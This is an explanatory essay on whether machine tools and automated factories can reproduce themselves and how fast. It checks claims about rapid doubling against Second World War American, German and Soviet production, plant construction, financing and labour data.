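# Self-replicating machine tools and the doubling time of automated factories

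## What does it mean for machine tools to reproduce themselves?

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal parts, such as a lathe, milling machine, planer or grinder. Factories use machine tools to make all kinds of other machinery. Examples from UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, include power stations, rolling mills, typewriters and motor cars. In *The Machine Tool Industry Problems and Prospects in an International Perspective*, Carlsson (1983) called the industry that builds machine tools "tiny but crucial" because about half of manufacturing industries depend on its products.

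Machine tools also make the parts of other machine tools, so people have asked whether a stock of them could multiply, and how quickly. One claim about the Second World War is that machine tools could duplicate factories within months. More recent estimates concern factories that would run without human workers. Both the claim and the estimates depend on what gets copied and what has to come from outside.

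### What a machine shop can and cannot copy

A lathe spins a piece of metal while a cutting tool moves along it, producing round parts such as shafts and screws. A milling machine spins the cutter instead and moves the workpiece past it on a table, leaving flat faces, slots or gear teeth. A planer slides a large workpiece back and forth under a stationary tool that shaves off a strip at each pass, so it suits long flat surfaces. Grinders remove very thin layers with an abrasive wheel and can finish hardened steel. In drilling, the block can stay still while the drills descend into it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Machine Tools*.

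Machine tools with these abilities can make most of a lathe. Its bed is a long iron casting with straight guideways, which a planer can cut and a grinder can finish. A milling machine can cut its gears. Another lathe can turn its spindle and cut its lead screw, a threaded rod that moves the cutting tool a fixed distance for each turn of the spindle. *The Evolution of Machine Tools*, a set of teaching notes from East Tennessee State University, credits the English inventor Henry Maudslay with the first powered lathe to have a lead screw, in 1800, and calls it "a machine that builds itself" because it could cut another lead screw. In the online discussion *Self replicating machines*, a machinist writing as teenut argued that a lathe with its bed and headstock in place can even bore the hole for its own spindle.

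Single machines still cannot fully copy themselves. Gear Technology's *The Tin Woodman and Mother Machines* recalls an operator's saying about a milling machine, "You can make a Bridgeport on a Bridgeport", but explains that this is only shorthand for the machine's versatility. A group of machines does better because each can make what the others cannot. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that a factory could make and assemble all its own parts even if no individual machine in it could do so. They also quote the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who imagined a tool factory that could reproduce its own "essential component parts".

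Copies of a machine tool need not become less accurate with each generation. Machinists had methods for preventing this before 1850, including one for making flat surfaces. A worker coats a metal plate with dye, rubs it against a second plate, and scrapes away the high spots that the dye reveals. Two plates can fit perfectly while both are curved, one bulging and the other hollow. A third plate exposes this error. If every plate fits both of the others, all three must be flat, because two bulging plates cannot fit each other. (The worker also turns the plates by 90 degrees between rubbings to catch any twist.) This procedure doesn't require a flatter plate to copy from. Similar methods let a lathe cut a more accurate screw than its own, though all these methods take skill and time.

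Modern builders make machine tools with their own machine tools. Hanson reports in *Exploring mother machines* that a Mazak vice president said the firm uses only its own machines for this work, and that DMG Mori makes many major components of two product lines on six of its own milling machines in California. These facts are also sales claims, because a builder wants customers to know that its products are good enough for its own factory. They also concern only the cutting of parts, which is one stage of making a machine. The same article mentions large iron castings, proper foundations and air-conditioned halls, which milling machines do not produce.

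Several other things are hard for a machine shop to make:

- Ball and roller bearings need very round, hard and uniform parts, which specialised plants turn out in bulk.
- Electric motors need insulated copper wire, magnetic steel and winding equipment.
- Electronic controls need chips, and a chip factory has almost nothing in common with a machine shop.
- Cutting tools need carbide or special alloy steels, and grinding wheels need abrasives.

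A determined shop could avoid some of this by going back to older designs with plain bearings and simpler tool steels, but its machines would cut more slowly. A large firm can also do more of the work itself. An Okuma manager says in Hanson's article that the company designs and makes its own motors, drives and controls, though the chips and raw materials would still come from outside.

The 1947 census of American manufactures gives a rough idea of how much of their own production work ordinary plants did. Bowman and Phillips (1957), in *Conceptual and Statistical Problems in Estimating Capital Coefficients for Four Metal Fabricating Industries*, found that value added made up 69 percent of the value of the machine-tool industry's shipments, and materials, supplies, fuel, electricity and contract work made up the rest. Of the 262 plants that reported their metalworking operations, 170 carried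 out only one or two of the twelve on the census list, typically machining and perhaps heat treatment. Only nine carried out more than six. Most plants therefore probably bought their castings and forgings.

This kind of self-sufficiency is called closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply itself. The census figure of 69 percent does not measure closure. It includes wages and profits, which makes the plants look more self-sufficient than they were, but the other 31 percent includes purchases from other machine-tool plants, which the industry did supply to itself. Closure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. It is low for a single lathe, higher for a well-equipped shop, and close to complete for an industrial economy with its own mines and power stations. A high figure can also mislead, because a shop that makes 98 percent of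 a lathe by weight still cannot produce a working one if it has no source of bearings.

People are the other missing input. Freitas and Merkle say a factory lacks only "process control closure" if it contains every machine needed to make another such factory but still needs human operators. Full automation would provide that closure, since it means that machines do all the physical and mental work of production, including making more machines. *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, places fully autonomous robot factories after a stage in which AI systems direct human workers. No country is near full automation today. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) explains that full automation would matter so much for growth because nobody can manufacture new human workers, however cheap machines become.

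### Output, stock and factories

Claims about machine tools multiplying often mix up three quantities: how many machine tools an industry makes in a year (a flow), how many are in use (a stock), and how many complete factories exist. Suppose a country has 1,000 machine tools in use, none wear out, and its toolmakers raise their output over three years as follows.

| Year | New machine tools made | In use at year's end |
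|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | 40 | 1,040 |
| 2 | 90 | 1,130 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,250 |

Yearly output has tripled, while the stock of machines has grown by a quarter. If 20 old machines were scrapped each year, the stock would reach only 1,190, but output would still have tripled.

Toolmakers can manage this because they own only a small part of the stock of machine tools. They can run a second and third shift, borrow capacity from other metalworking firms, or drop the models that take longest to build. None of these steps requires three times as many machines, but none can keep raising output for long, since a day has only three shifts. Firms can also add equipment without shipping more. Bowman and Phillips mention a machine-tool firm that applied for government help with new facilities so that it could subcontract less, though it expected no increase in shipments.

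The number of factories can grow at yet another rate. Suppose the original 1,000 machines filled ten factories of 100 each. The 250 new machines would be enough to equip two and a half more, but a factory also needs the right mix of machines, a building, a power supply and a trained workforce. If only one new building is finished in those three years, the country gains one factory, and the other 150 machines go into existing plants or storage.

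Whether growth continues also depends on where the new machines go. The economist Adolph Lowe built this into a model of how an economy forms its capital. In *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation*, Lowe (1955) called equipment that makes more equipment "primary equipment" and equipment that makes consumer goods "secondary equipment". In Halevi's (2016) reading, Lowe singled out machine tools as the branch that can both reproduce itself and make machines for other uses. A new lathe adds to next year's supply of lathes if it goes to a toolmaker, but to the supply of cars if it goes to a car plant. If all 250 new machines in the example went to car plants, the toolmakers would have no more equipment than when they started. Lowe admitted that the distinction is blurred in practice, since some machine tools serve both purposes.

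Machine tools are only one part of the capital stock, which is all the machines, buildings and infrastructure in use. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates that the privately owned stock of the United States is worth about $27 trillion, or about $34 trillion with the highways, water systems and publicly owned electric utilities that private industry relies on. An economy that copied its factories but not this infrastructure would soon run short of roads and power.

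### Payback time and doubling time

Suppose a machine shop has $1 million worth of equipment and makes $650,000 worth of new machine tools a year. Its equipment wears out at 15 percent a year, so $150,000 of that output only replaces what wears out. The remaining $500,000 is output net of wear.

The payback time is the time the shop takes to produce output equal to its own cost. Here that is 1 million divided by 500,000 a year, or 2 years. If the shop puts all its net output back into toolmaking, its growth rate is the inverse of the payback time, or 50 percent per year. The doubling time is the time the stock of machines takes to double. It is shorter than the payback time because new machines can start making more machines as soon as they are ready. If they sat in a warehouse instead, doubling would also take 2 years. The more often the shop puts its new tools to use, the sooner its stock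 doubles.

| When new tools start work | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 |
| Once a year | 1.71 |
| Twice a year | 1.55 |
| Every month | 1.41 |
| Continuously | 1.39 |

With continuous reinvestment, the stock after *t* years is worth 1 million × e^(0.5*t*). It doubles when 0.5*t* equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years. By the end of the second year, when the original shop has just paid for itself, the stock is worth about 2.7 million.

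The doubling time depends heavily on subtracting wear. Using the full 650,000 would give a doubling time of about 1.1 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* takes yearly depreciation from US national accounts, typically 10 to 20 percent for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures. These rates may overstate how fast machine tools physically decay, since a large share of measured depreciation is obsolescence. Hanson describes a 30-year-old boring machine in Ohio that, according to the shop's manufacturing manager, is about as good as when it left the factory.

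The same formula can give very different doubling times for yearly output and for the stock of machine tools. In the country with 1,000 machine tools, yearly output tripled between the first year and the third, which implies a doubling time of about 1.3 years. The stock grew by a quarter in three years, and at that pace it would take more than nine years to double.

A short payback time for toolmakers is also a poor guide to how fast the rest of the economy can grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates payback times for whole sectors from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others. Assuming that robots and computers have replaced workers and that plants run at emergency rates, it finds that machine-tool manufacturing repays its capital in 0.079 years, or about 29 days, and machine shops in 19 days. But the whole economy can grow at most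 1.15 per year in the model, doubling in about seven months. Toolmakers in such an economy would spend most of their effort equipping slower sectors, such as electricity generation.

The 1.4-year doubling time assumes that the shop can always buy enough metal, bearings, motors and electronics, that a finished building with a power connection is ready for each new machine, and that a skilled operator is available to run it. If the doubling continued for seven years, a shop that began with ten machinists would need 320, and finding them would be difficult. Duke and Brand (1981) noted that American machine-tool firms tended to keep highly skilled workers on the payroll even when output fell, which lowered productivity. This suggests that the firms did not expect to replace them easily.

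Any one of these inputs can limit growth. An input that grows at 5 percent a year takes about 14 years to double. Once the machines need more of it than is available, output can grow no faster than 5 percent a year unless the shop finds a way to use less of it per machine. On these figures, the machines themselves could double in well under two years. Which of the other inputs can grow as fast?

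## Could machine tools double in months during the Second World War?

The number of machine tools in use in the United States rose by only about 70 percent between the start of 1940 and the end of 1944, so it did not double in months, or even in five years. This happened even though American toolmakers were shipping about twelve times as much a year by 1942 as they had in the 1930s. American rearmament is a good test of how fast machine tools can multiply, because the country urgently wanted more of them and the war did almost no damage to its factories. The toolmakers might still have been able to double their own equipment within a year if they had kept their output for themselves.

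### Where the claim comes from

It is unclear who first claimed that wartime machine tools could duplicate factories within months. A limited search found nobody who said so during the war, although trade journals and government papers from the 1940s could contain such a statement. Until someone finds one, it is safer to treat the claim as a later inference.

This claim may originate in the work of Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has written and spoken about automated growth. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, he argues that a fully automated economy could double in well under a year. The host, Rob Wiblin, objects that larger and more complicated organisms tend to reproduce more slowly, so a complicated economy might need years. Shulman answers that large animals grow slowly partly because food is hard to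 get, and that well-fed farm chickens become enormous in six weeks. He adds that humans spend years learning, while a trained AI system's knowledge can be copied. Neither man mentions machine tools or the war in this exchange.

Shulman did bring up the war a year earlier in an interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, where he said that the conversion of American industry to military production "took place over several years". He used it as a precedent for converting car factories to make robots, which doesn't require machines to copy themselves. He based his estimate that robots could double in months on costs instead, mainly the price of a robot compared with the pay of the factory workers it could replace. Forethought is more cautious and tentatively estimates an initial doubling time of around a year for self-replicating robots.

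People could easily have inferred the wartime claim by misreading real figures. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* reported a forecast that the tool industry would soon be "doing the work of ten normal years in one". The forecast was for annual production, and the country already had about a million machine tools. A reader who knew that machine tools make machine tools might have mistakenly concluded that this total was growing tenfold.

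### Output grew twelvefold

American shipments of machine tools averaged $100 million a year between 1929 and 1938, according to *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013). From April 1942 to June 1943 they averaged $100 million a month. *Time* published figures from the tool builders' association for the years between.

| Period | Shipments, as a yearly rate | Doubling time since the row above |
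|---|---|---|
| 1929–38 (average) | $100 million | – |
| 1940 | $450 million | 11 months |
| 1941 | $775 million | 15 months |
| April 1942 – June 1943 | $1,200 million | 26 months |

The 11 months in the second row assumes that 1938 was an average year for the decade. The association seems to have considered about $150 million normal for a year, which would make the first doubling time 15 months. Either way, yearly output doubled in roughly a year at first, and then growth slowed. The association expected $1,500 million for 1942, but the industry probably fell short. It averaged $100 million a month over the last nine months of the year, so it would have had to ship $600 million in the first three to reach that total.

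The table gives dollar values, and shortages pushed up American prices, so the number of tools made must have doubled more slowly than those values did. Yearly totals can also hide shorter bursts of growth, but these totals are hard to reconcile with several doublings a few months apart.

It is harder to say how far output fell after the middle of 1943. American Machinist, a trade magazine, puts production during the war at about 800,000 machine tools. Ristuccia and Tooze's figure for the average cost of the tools American firms added, converted back into dollars, is about $5,500, which would make the 800,000 worth about $4.4 billion. If the magazine's count starts in 1940, toolmakers had shipped roughly $3 billion of that by June 1943. The remaining $1.4 billion, spread over the 26 months to the end of the war, comes to about $55 million a month, or a little over half the peak rate. But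 if the magazine counted only from Pearl Harbor, the same calculation would show hardly any fall.

### The stock grew by about 70 percent

Most of what historians know about the American stock of machine tools comes from *American Machinist*, which took an inventory of metalworking equipment every five years from 1925 to 1945. These inventories were sample surveys. For the 1935 inventory, the magazine sent out 10,000 questionnaires, then scaled up the answers from each industry by its number of wage earners. The sample seems to have covered between 15 and 50 percent of the workers in each industry, which is large, but nobody can tell whether the firms that replied had more machines than those that did not. The War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, relied heavily on the same inventories, so its figures are not an independent check.

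By this count, American metalworking firms had 896,000 machine tools at the beginning of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944. That increase of 69 percent in five years implies a doubling time of about 6.6 years. Another total for 1940, 941,000, includes a slightly different set of machines and implies a doubling time of 7.3 years. These counts don't reflect that firms were buying larger and more complex machines. When Ristuccia and Tooze weight the machines by their American prices in 1942, the stock grows by 13.2 percent a year and would double in about 5.6 years.

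Growth must have been faster in the peak months than over the five years as a whole, but it was still too slow for the stock to double in months. At $5,500 each, the peak rate of $100 million a month equals about 18,000 machine tools a month, or 217,000 a year. The stock at the time was probably around 1.2 million. Even if American firms had kept every new tool and scrapped nothing, a year at the peak rate would have added 18 percent, and at that rate the stock would take more than four years to double.

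The stock of machine tools had shrunk during the Depression, from about 1,048,000 in 1930 to 941,000 in 1940. Only 29 percent of the machines in use at the end of 1939, or about 273,000, had come into service since 1929. The other 668,000 were left from the 1930 stock, so firms had got rid of about 380,000 machines in ten years, or roughly 4.5 percent a year. That rate is well below the depreciation rates in US national accounts, which supports the view that machine tools last longer than accountants assume. Much of the wartime boom therefore made up for a decade in which firms had bought too few tools to replace the ones they scrapped.

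Some types of machine multiplied much faster than the total.

| Type of machine | January 1940 | January 1945 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread grinders | 767 | 5,941 | 1.7 |
| Centreless grinders | 3,105 | 14,769 | 2.2 |
| Gear-cutting machines | 20,753 | 55,034 | 3.6 |
| Turret lathes | 47,908 | 101,912 | 4.6 |
| Milling machines | 94,113 | 171,763 | 5.8 |
| Engine lathes | 95,003 | 140,214 | 8.9 |
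| Planers | 15,248 | 16,427 | 47 |

American toolmakers concentrated on scarce thread grinders, which finish screw threads very accurately, and increased their number nearly eightfold in five years. Ristuccia and Tooze call the fastest-growing types of machine "bottleneck tools", because factories could not have raised their output without them. But the 5,200 extra thread grinders were less than 1 percent of the new machines. The toolmakers could not have given every type the same priority, because all types competed for the same castings, motors and skilled fitters.

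### Germany had more machine tools and no faster growth

Germany is a useful comparison because it began rearming years earlier and ended the war with slightly more machine tools than the United States. In the middle row below, the American figures are for January 1940 and the German ones come from an official 1938 survey.

| Year | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 1,048,000 | 702,000 |
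| 1940 / 1938 | 941,000 | 990,000 |
| January 1945 | 1,518,000 | 1,565,000 |

The German stock grew by 58 percent in a little under seven years, which implies a doubling time of about ten years. The 1938 survey was detailed, covering 174 types of tool in 27 branches of metalworking, but the figures for the last years of the war rest on weaker evidence. Ristuccia and Tooze think it quite possible that Germany had twice as many machine tools in 1944 as in 1929. If so, that doubling took fifteen years and is the only one in either country's record.

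German and American firms also bought different machines. German firms kept buying ordinary engine lathes, whose number rose from 147,000 in 1938 to 284,000 in 1945, and ended the war with nearly three times as many per worker as American firms. A general-purpose lathe can make parts for almost anything, including other machine tools. If having plenty of these lathes were enough to start rapid self-copying, it should have happened in Germany.

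The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German industry at the end of the war, believed that German firms had hoarded machine tools as protection against inflation. Ristuccia and Tooze accept that some firms may have done this, but they show that the stock grew because firms bought new machines, not because they kept old ones. The machine tools Germany added between 1938 and 1945 cost an average of 7,355 Reichsmarks each. Those added in America cost almost three times as much at the exchange rate German officials used, though most of the gap reflects higher American prices for the same kind of tool. German industry also depended on forced and slave labour during the war, so its output and use of machines are a poor guide to how a normal economy would expand.

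### Could toolmakers have copied their own equipment in months?

Toolmakers owned only a small part of the national stock of machine tools, so doubling that stock is a demanding test. A weaker version of the claim is that toolmakers could have duplicated their own machines within months. Checking it requires comparing their monthly output with the equipment they used to produce it.

Output peaked at about 18,000 machine tools a month. Ristuccia and Tooze don't say how many machines the toolmakers themselves owned, though a count may well survive, since the *American Machinist* inventories divided the machines among twenty industries. Without that number, one can only work out what it would have to be for machine tools to double in months.

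Suppose toolmakers owned 10 percent of the country's 1.2 million machine tools, or 120,000. At 18,000 a month, they would have made that many more in about 6.6 months, which is their payback time. If they had immediately used each new tool to make more tools, their equipment would have doubled in 0.693 × 6.6, or about 4.6 months. The table gives the same calculation for other shares. Its last column counts only 69 percent of toolmakers' shipments as their own work, the figure from the 1947 census, because they bought some materials and parts from other firms.

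| Toolmakers' share of all machine tools | Machines they owned | Doubling time (months) | Doubling time, own work only (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60,000 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 240,000 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| 30% | 360,000 | 13.8 | 19.9 |

A doubling time of six months or less would require toolmakers to have owned at most 13 percent of the country's machine tools, or 9 percent if only their own work counts. That seems believable for an industry that Carlsson called tiny. Matching the modern payback estimate of 29 days for machine-tool manufacturing would be much harder, because it would require toolmakers to have owned only about 17,000 machines.

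Several things would have made the real doubling time longer than the figure in the table. Toolmakers needed unusually heavy equipment. American planers cost about $30,500 each and boring machines about $14,200, so 120,000 machines in toolmakers' shops were probably worth more than 120,000 average ones. Some of the $100 million a month may also have come from subcontractors, whose machines should be counted too. The table also leaves out everything in a toolmaking works that isn't a machine tool, such as cranes, furnaces and the building.

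Delays matter as well. If each new tool took six months to ship, install and put to work, the doubling time in the 10 percent case would rise from 4.6 months to nearly 8. (The growth rate *g* then has to satisfy *g* = *r* × e^(−6*g*), where *r* is 1 divided by the payback time of 6.6 months. This gives about 8.9 percent a month instead of 15.)

The toolmakers' suppliers would also have had to keep up. A wartime pamphlet, *production goes to war*, traced weapons production back past the machine tools to metal forging, steel furnaces and smelters. A toolmaking industry that doubled every eight months would have needed eight times as much iron and steel after two years, and mills already supplying steel for ships and tanks could not have met that demand for long. The industry would also have needed eight times as many workers, unless each worker could produce more. Rosenblatt, in *Producing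 a Machine Tool Revolution*, argues that only highly skilled people could build new kinds of machine tool, one at a time. This was probably less true of standard models, which firms could make in batches.

With enough metal, parts and labour, the wartime machine tool industry could plausibly have duplicated its own machine tools in less than a year, perhaps in six months, but probably not several times in a row. The claim about duplicating factories goes further still, because most factories did not make machine tools.

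### Most new tools made weapons

Wartime toolmakers never tried to keep doubling their own equipment, because the country wanted machine tools to make aircraft engines, guns and tanks. In Lowe's model, almost all the new machine tools would count as secondary equipment, with weapons taking the place of consumer goods.

Ristuccia and Tooze do not say how many new machines went to toolmakers, but we can estimate a rough ceiling. The toolmakers' output grew by a factor of 2.7 between 1940 and the peak. If they owned 10 percent of the country's machine tools at the start of 1940, or about 90,000, and expanded their equipment as fast as their output, they would have needed about 150,000 new machines. That is roughly a quarter of the 622,000 the whole country added. If they owned 5 percent, they would have needed about an eighth. They probably took fewer in both cases, since they could also run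 their existing machines for more hours a day.

The mix of new machines supports the same conclusion. Toolmakers use planers to cut the long beds of lathes and other large castings, yet the number of planers in the country rose by only 8 percent during the war. The number of honing and lapping machines, which were especially important for mass-producing engines, rose almost sevenfold. This is only weak evidence, because toolmakers could have run their planers on extra shifts or used large milling machines instead.

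A country at war has good reason to send new machine tools straight to weapons factories. Suppose a new lathe takes six months to reach a plant and start work. In a shell factory, it makes shells from month 6. A toolmaker who gets the lathe instead, and needs seven months to make another, has two lathes by month 13. If both then go to the shell factory, they start work there in month 19. They make shells twice as fast as the single lathe, but they start 13 months later, so their total output only catches up in month 32.

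By this reckoning, a lathe finished after December 1942 would have produced more shells before the war ended in August 1945 if it went directly to the shell factory. Planners did not know when the war would end, and the six and seven months are only illustrative, but people at the time worried about the same delay. Time magazine pointed out that most of the weapons then in use had been made six months earlier, in plants that opened in 1941, with machine tools ordered in late 1940. Tools made in the year of the article would produce weapons that saw action only in late 1943 or 1944.

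The same trade-off applied in Germany. Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that for every machine tool it installed, Germany could have had another artillery piece or a tractor. American metalworking produced more with fewer new machines. Between 1939 and 1944, its output grew 4.6-fold and its workforce 2.6-fold, while its stock of machine tools grew only 1.6-fold. The number of workers per machine rose by about 60 percent, as one would expect if factories added second and third shifts.

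Ristuccia and Tooze split the growth in output into its sources with a standard formula, which multiplies the growth in capital by 0.3 and the growth in labour by 0.7, and counts the rest as higher productivity. From 1929 to 1944, American metalworking output rose by 282 percent, the number of machine tools by 36 percent and the workforce by 133 percent. More machines account for about 11 percentage points of the 282, more workers for about 93, and higher productivity for the remaining 178. The formula probably understates the contribution of the new machines, because it counts a scarce thread grinder the same as any other machine, even if a whole engine line was held up for lack of it. It also counts better machines as higher productivity. Even so, American firms clearly made far more weapons without a matching increase in machine tools.

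This also helps to explain why orders dried up, since a factory that has all the machines it needs buys only replacements for those that wear out. The number of American plants making aircraft engines and propellers rose from 41 in 1940 to 81 in 1943, according to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*. The official army history, which the Independent Institute cites, put the expansion of war plants in the three years to 1943 at half of all investment in manufacturing facilities over the previous two decades. Once those plants had their equipment, toolmakers lost most of their customers. In another wartime article, Time reported predictions that the tool industry was destroying its own market, because the war plants were nearly complete and their machines would last for years after the war.

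The gloom was partly justified. American metalworking output hardly rose between 1943 and 1944, and fell by a quarter in 1945. According to American Machinist, 300,000 surplus machine tools came onto the market after the war. That was more than the number of machines that American metalworking firms had bought during the 1930s and were still using at the end of the decade.

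## How fast were whole war factories built, equipped and staffed?

Two well-documented American war plants took about 14 and 17 months to go from bare ground to their first finished product, and two and a half to three years to reach their best pace. Machine tools were only part of what such a plant needed. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied the monthly reports of wartime aircraft plants and found that structures made up 60 percent of capital investment in the airframe industry. New floor space typically came into use about nine months after a company had spent the money. The delay between committing materials to new capital and that capital starting to produce is called a construction lag.

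### From bare ground to full production

Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in April 1941, and the first B-24 bomber flew from there 17 months later, in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* gives 14 months, perhaps because it counts to when the first bomber left the assembly line rather than when it flew. A museum caption, The Henry Ford's *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground*, dates a ground-breaking ceremony to September 1940, which would add seven months, but April 1941 fits the other accounts better.

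Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, had promised one bomber an hour. Willow Run reached that rate in April 1944, three years after ground-breaking. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* records that two nine-hour shifts built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours that month. Sorensen's own account, reproduced by Strategos, says the plant took two years to build and came through on schedule, though critics at the time called it "Willit Run?"

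Part of the trouble was that the Army kept changing the bomber. It issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and later changes delayed and sometimes stopped production. Ford also shaped parts with hard steel dies instead of the soft metal ones that people thought were gentler on aluminium. Steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, but they were probably expensive to replace when the design changed. The Army and the War Production Board dealt with the design changes by buying standard models and modifying them in separate centres after they left the factory.

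Willow Run also had trouble with staffing. It needed about 40,000 workers, who were expected to commute. Many could not, so builders had to put up a new town for them.

The California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, began work on its Los Angeles yard in January 1941. It built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) reconstructs Calship's history from government records. Calship laid its first keel on 24 May 1941, while much of the yard was still under construction, and took about nine months to deliver the ship. By June 1943 it could build one in 31 days. The yard kept changing because Calship's first contract was for only 31 ships and it eventually built 336.

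| | Willow Run | Calship |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began | April 1941 | January 1941 |
| First aircraft or ship | September 1942 (17 months) | February 1942 (14 months) |
| Planned rate or fastest ship | April 1944 (36 months) | June 1943 (30 months) |

A delay like Willow Run's would have slowed even toolmakers who kept all their output for themselves. If they owned 10 percent of the country's machine tools, a 17-month wait for a factory to house each new tool would have raised their doubling time from 4.6 months to about 12, even if the buildings cost nothing. Toolmakers could have shortened the wait by starting the buildings before the tools were ready, much as Calship started building ships before its yard was ready.

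### Who paid for the plants

Construction could not start until someone agreed to pay for it. In June 1940 a government adviser asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, to finance an engine plant near Cincinnati that would make over 12,000 aircraft engines a year. According to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, the agency offered the manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, a loan for the whole cost of the plant, to be repaid only out of engine sales, but the company turned it down. Aircraft companies feared that military orders would stop long before new plants had paid for themselves, and the law capped Curtiss-Wright's profits at 8 percent of the contract price.

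The government's solution was the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the lending agency. It paid for factories, owned them, and leased them to private firms, which could buy them after the war. The government therefore bore the risk that a plant would be worthless in peacetime. By the end of the war the corporation owned 10 to 12 percent of American industrial capacity. Its investments accounted for 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of its magnesium and 71 percent of its aircraft and aircraft engines. One of its largest projects, the Dodge-Chicago plant, covered 6.3 million square feet and went up in 1942, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

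The federal government directly financed about two thirds of the roughly $25 billion the country spent on industrial facilities during the war. It also encouraged private investment by letting firms write off the cost of defence plants within five years. American Affairs puts the facilities that received this tax break at $6.5 billion, but most of the projects were fairly small.

Even this spending did not double American industrial capital quickly. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, estimates that government-owned plant equaled 8 percent of privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. If private capital had stayed the same size, the total would have grown by about 39 percent in three years. At that rate it would double in a little over six years, close to the doubling time for the number of machine tools. Field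 estimates that manufacturing capital grew by 6.75 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, which implies a doubling time of about ten years.

The aircraft industry expanded much faster because it had priority. According to Ilzetzki's figures, its floor space grew to close to 2.5 times its January 1942 level. If this took two years, the doubling time was about 18 months.

### Moving a factory instead of building one

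Soviet engineers got some relocated factories running within weeks, but they already had the machines. After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government moved more than 1,500 enterprises east by the end of the year, mostly to the Urals, the Volga region, Siberia and central Asia. Harrison (2009) reports in *Industry and the Economy* that the evacuation filled about a million railway trucks and may have involved up to an eighth of Soviet industry's assets.

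The fastest case Harrison gives is the Kharkov tractor factory, which left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Another case concerns a single machine. A tank works in Chelyabinsk needed a large press to stamp turret parts, and setting one up normally took four to six months. The managers brought in camp beds and food so that crews could work without the usual breaks, and the press was running within a fortnight. (Workers had already poured the concrete foundations, and the story comes from the official in charge, who had reason to make it impressive.)

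Other factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. The eastern regions were also short of housing, transport and power. The difference between seven weeks and more than a year suggests that shortages of labour and local services could delay a plant for longer than installing its machines did.

The evacuation saved existing Soviet capital but created very little new capital. Harrison estimates that gross investment fell to zero in 1942, so the capital stock shrank as machines wore out. Harrison's *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* reports that munitions production rose rapidly during the war, but total industrial output stayed below its prewar level until 1944. The main reason was that Germany occupied so much of the country.

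### Where the workers came from

American factories could expand quickly at first because many people were looking for work. In 1940 nearly one worker in seven was unemployed. Economists disagree about the exact rate, but Ilzetzki judges that the economy was close to full employment when the country entered the war in December 1941. Most of the growth in weapons production was still to come, and the armed forces took millions of workers away as they grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to over 12 million in 1945.

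Employers replaced some of these workers with women, teenagers and older people. Field doubts that the often-cited loss of skill mattered much. Aircraft plants valued women for assembling small parts and pulling cables through narrow fuselages. Experienced men had lost some of their advantage because the products were new to them too, so everyone needed training. Willow Run had its own classrooms, where new employees heard lectures on the aircraft industry and riveters learned their trade. The Henry Ford describes this training as constant.

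Companies could also switch a whole factory to war production and retrain its workers. According to Tassava, executives in many industries resisted this between 1940 and 1942 because they feared losing customers to competitors who kept making consumer goods.

Existing workers also put in longer hours. In the median aircraft plant, the average production worker worked nearly 50 hours a week in 1942 and about 45 from 1943. Plants also ran more shifts, which kept the machines busy for longer. Ilzetzki measures this as the hours people worked in a plant as a share of the hours they would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock. The typical share before and after the war was about 35 percent, or 60 hours a week. It peaked at 52 percent, or about 87 hours a week, at the end of 1942. Plants that were already stretched moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside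 suppliers within six months of a rise in demand.

A country can use most of these reserves only once. If employers had hired everyone who was unemployed in 1940, the number of people at work would have risen by about a sixth. Lengthening everyone's week from 40 to 50 hours would have added another quarter. Together these steps would have raised total hours worked by 46 percent, well short of a doubling. A plant that already runs 87 hours a week can't double its running time, because a week has only 168 hours.

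War industries grew more than this because they drew in people from other industries and from outside the workforce. Employment in American metalworking grew 2.6-fold during the war, and growing that much again would have taken nearly seven times the industry's 1939 workforce. Any further growth would soon have had to come from producing more per worker.

### Did productivity rise or fall?

Liberty ships are the most famous evidence that labour productivity rose. American shipyards delivered 2,580 of the standard cargo version, and the labour per ship fell steeply. Thompson gives these figures for the four largest yards.

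| Yard | First ship (thousand labour hours) | Last ship | Best ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735 | 475 | 406 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 352 | 302 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199 | 465 | 412 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 530 | 294 |

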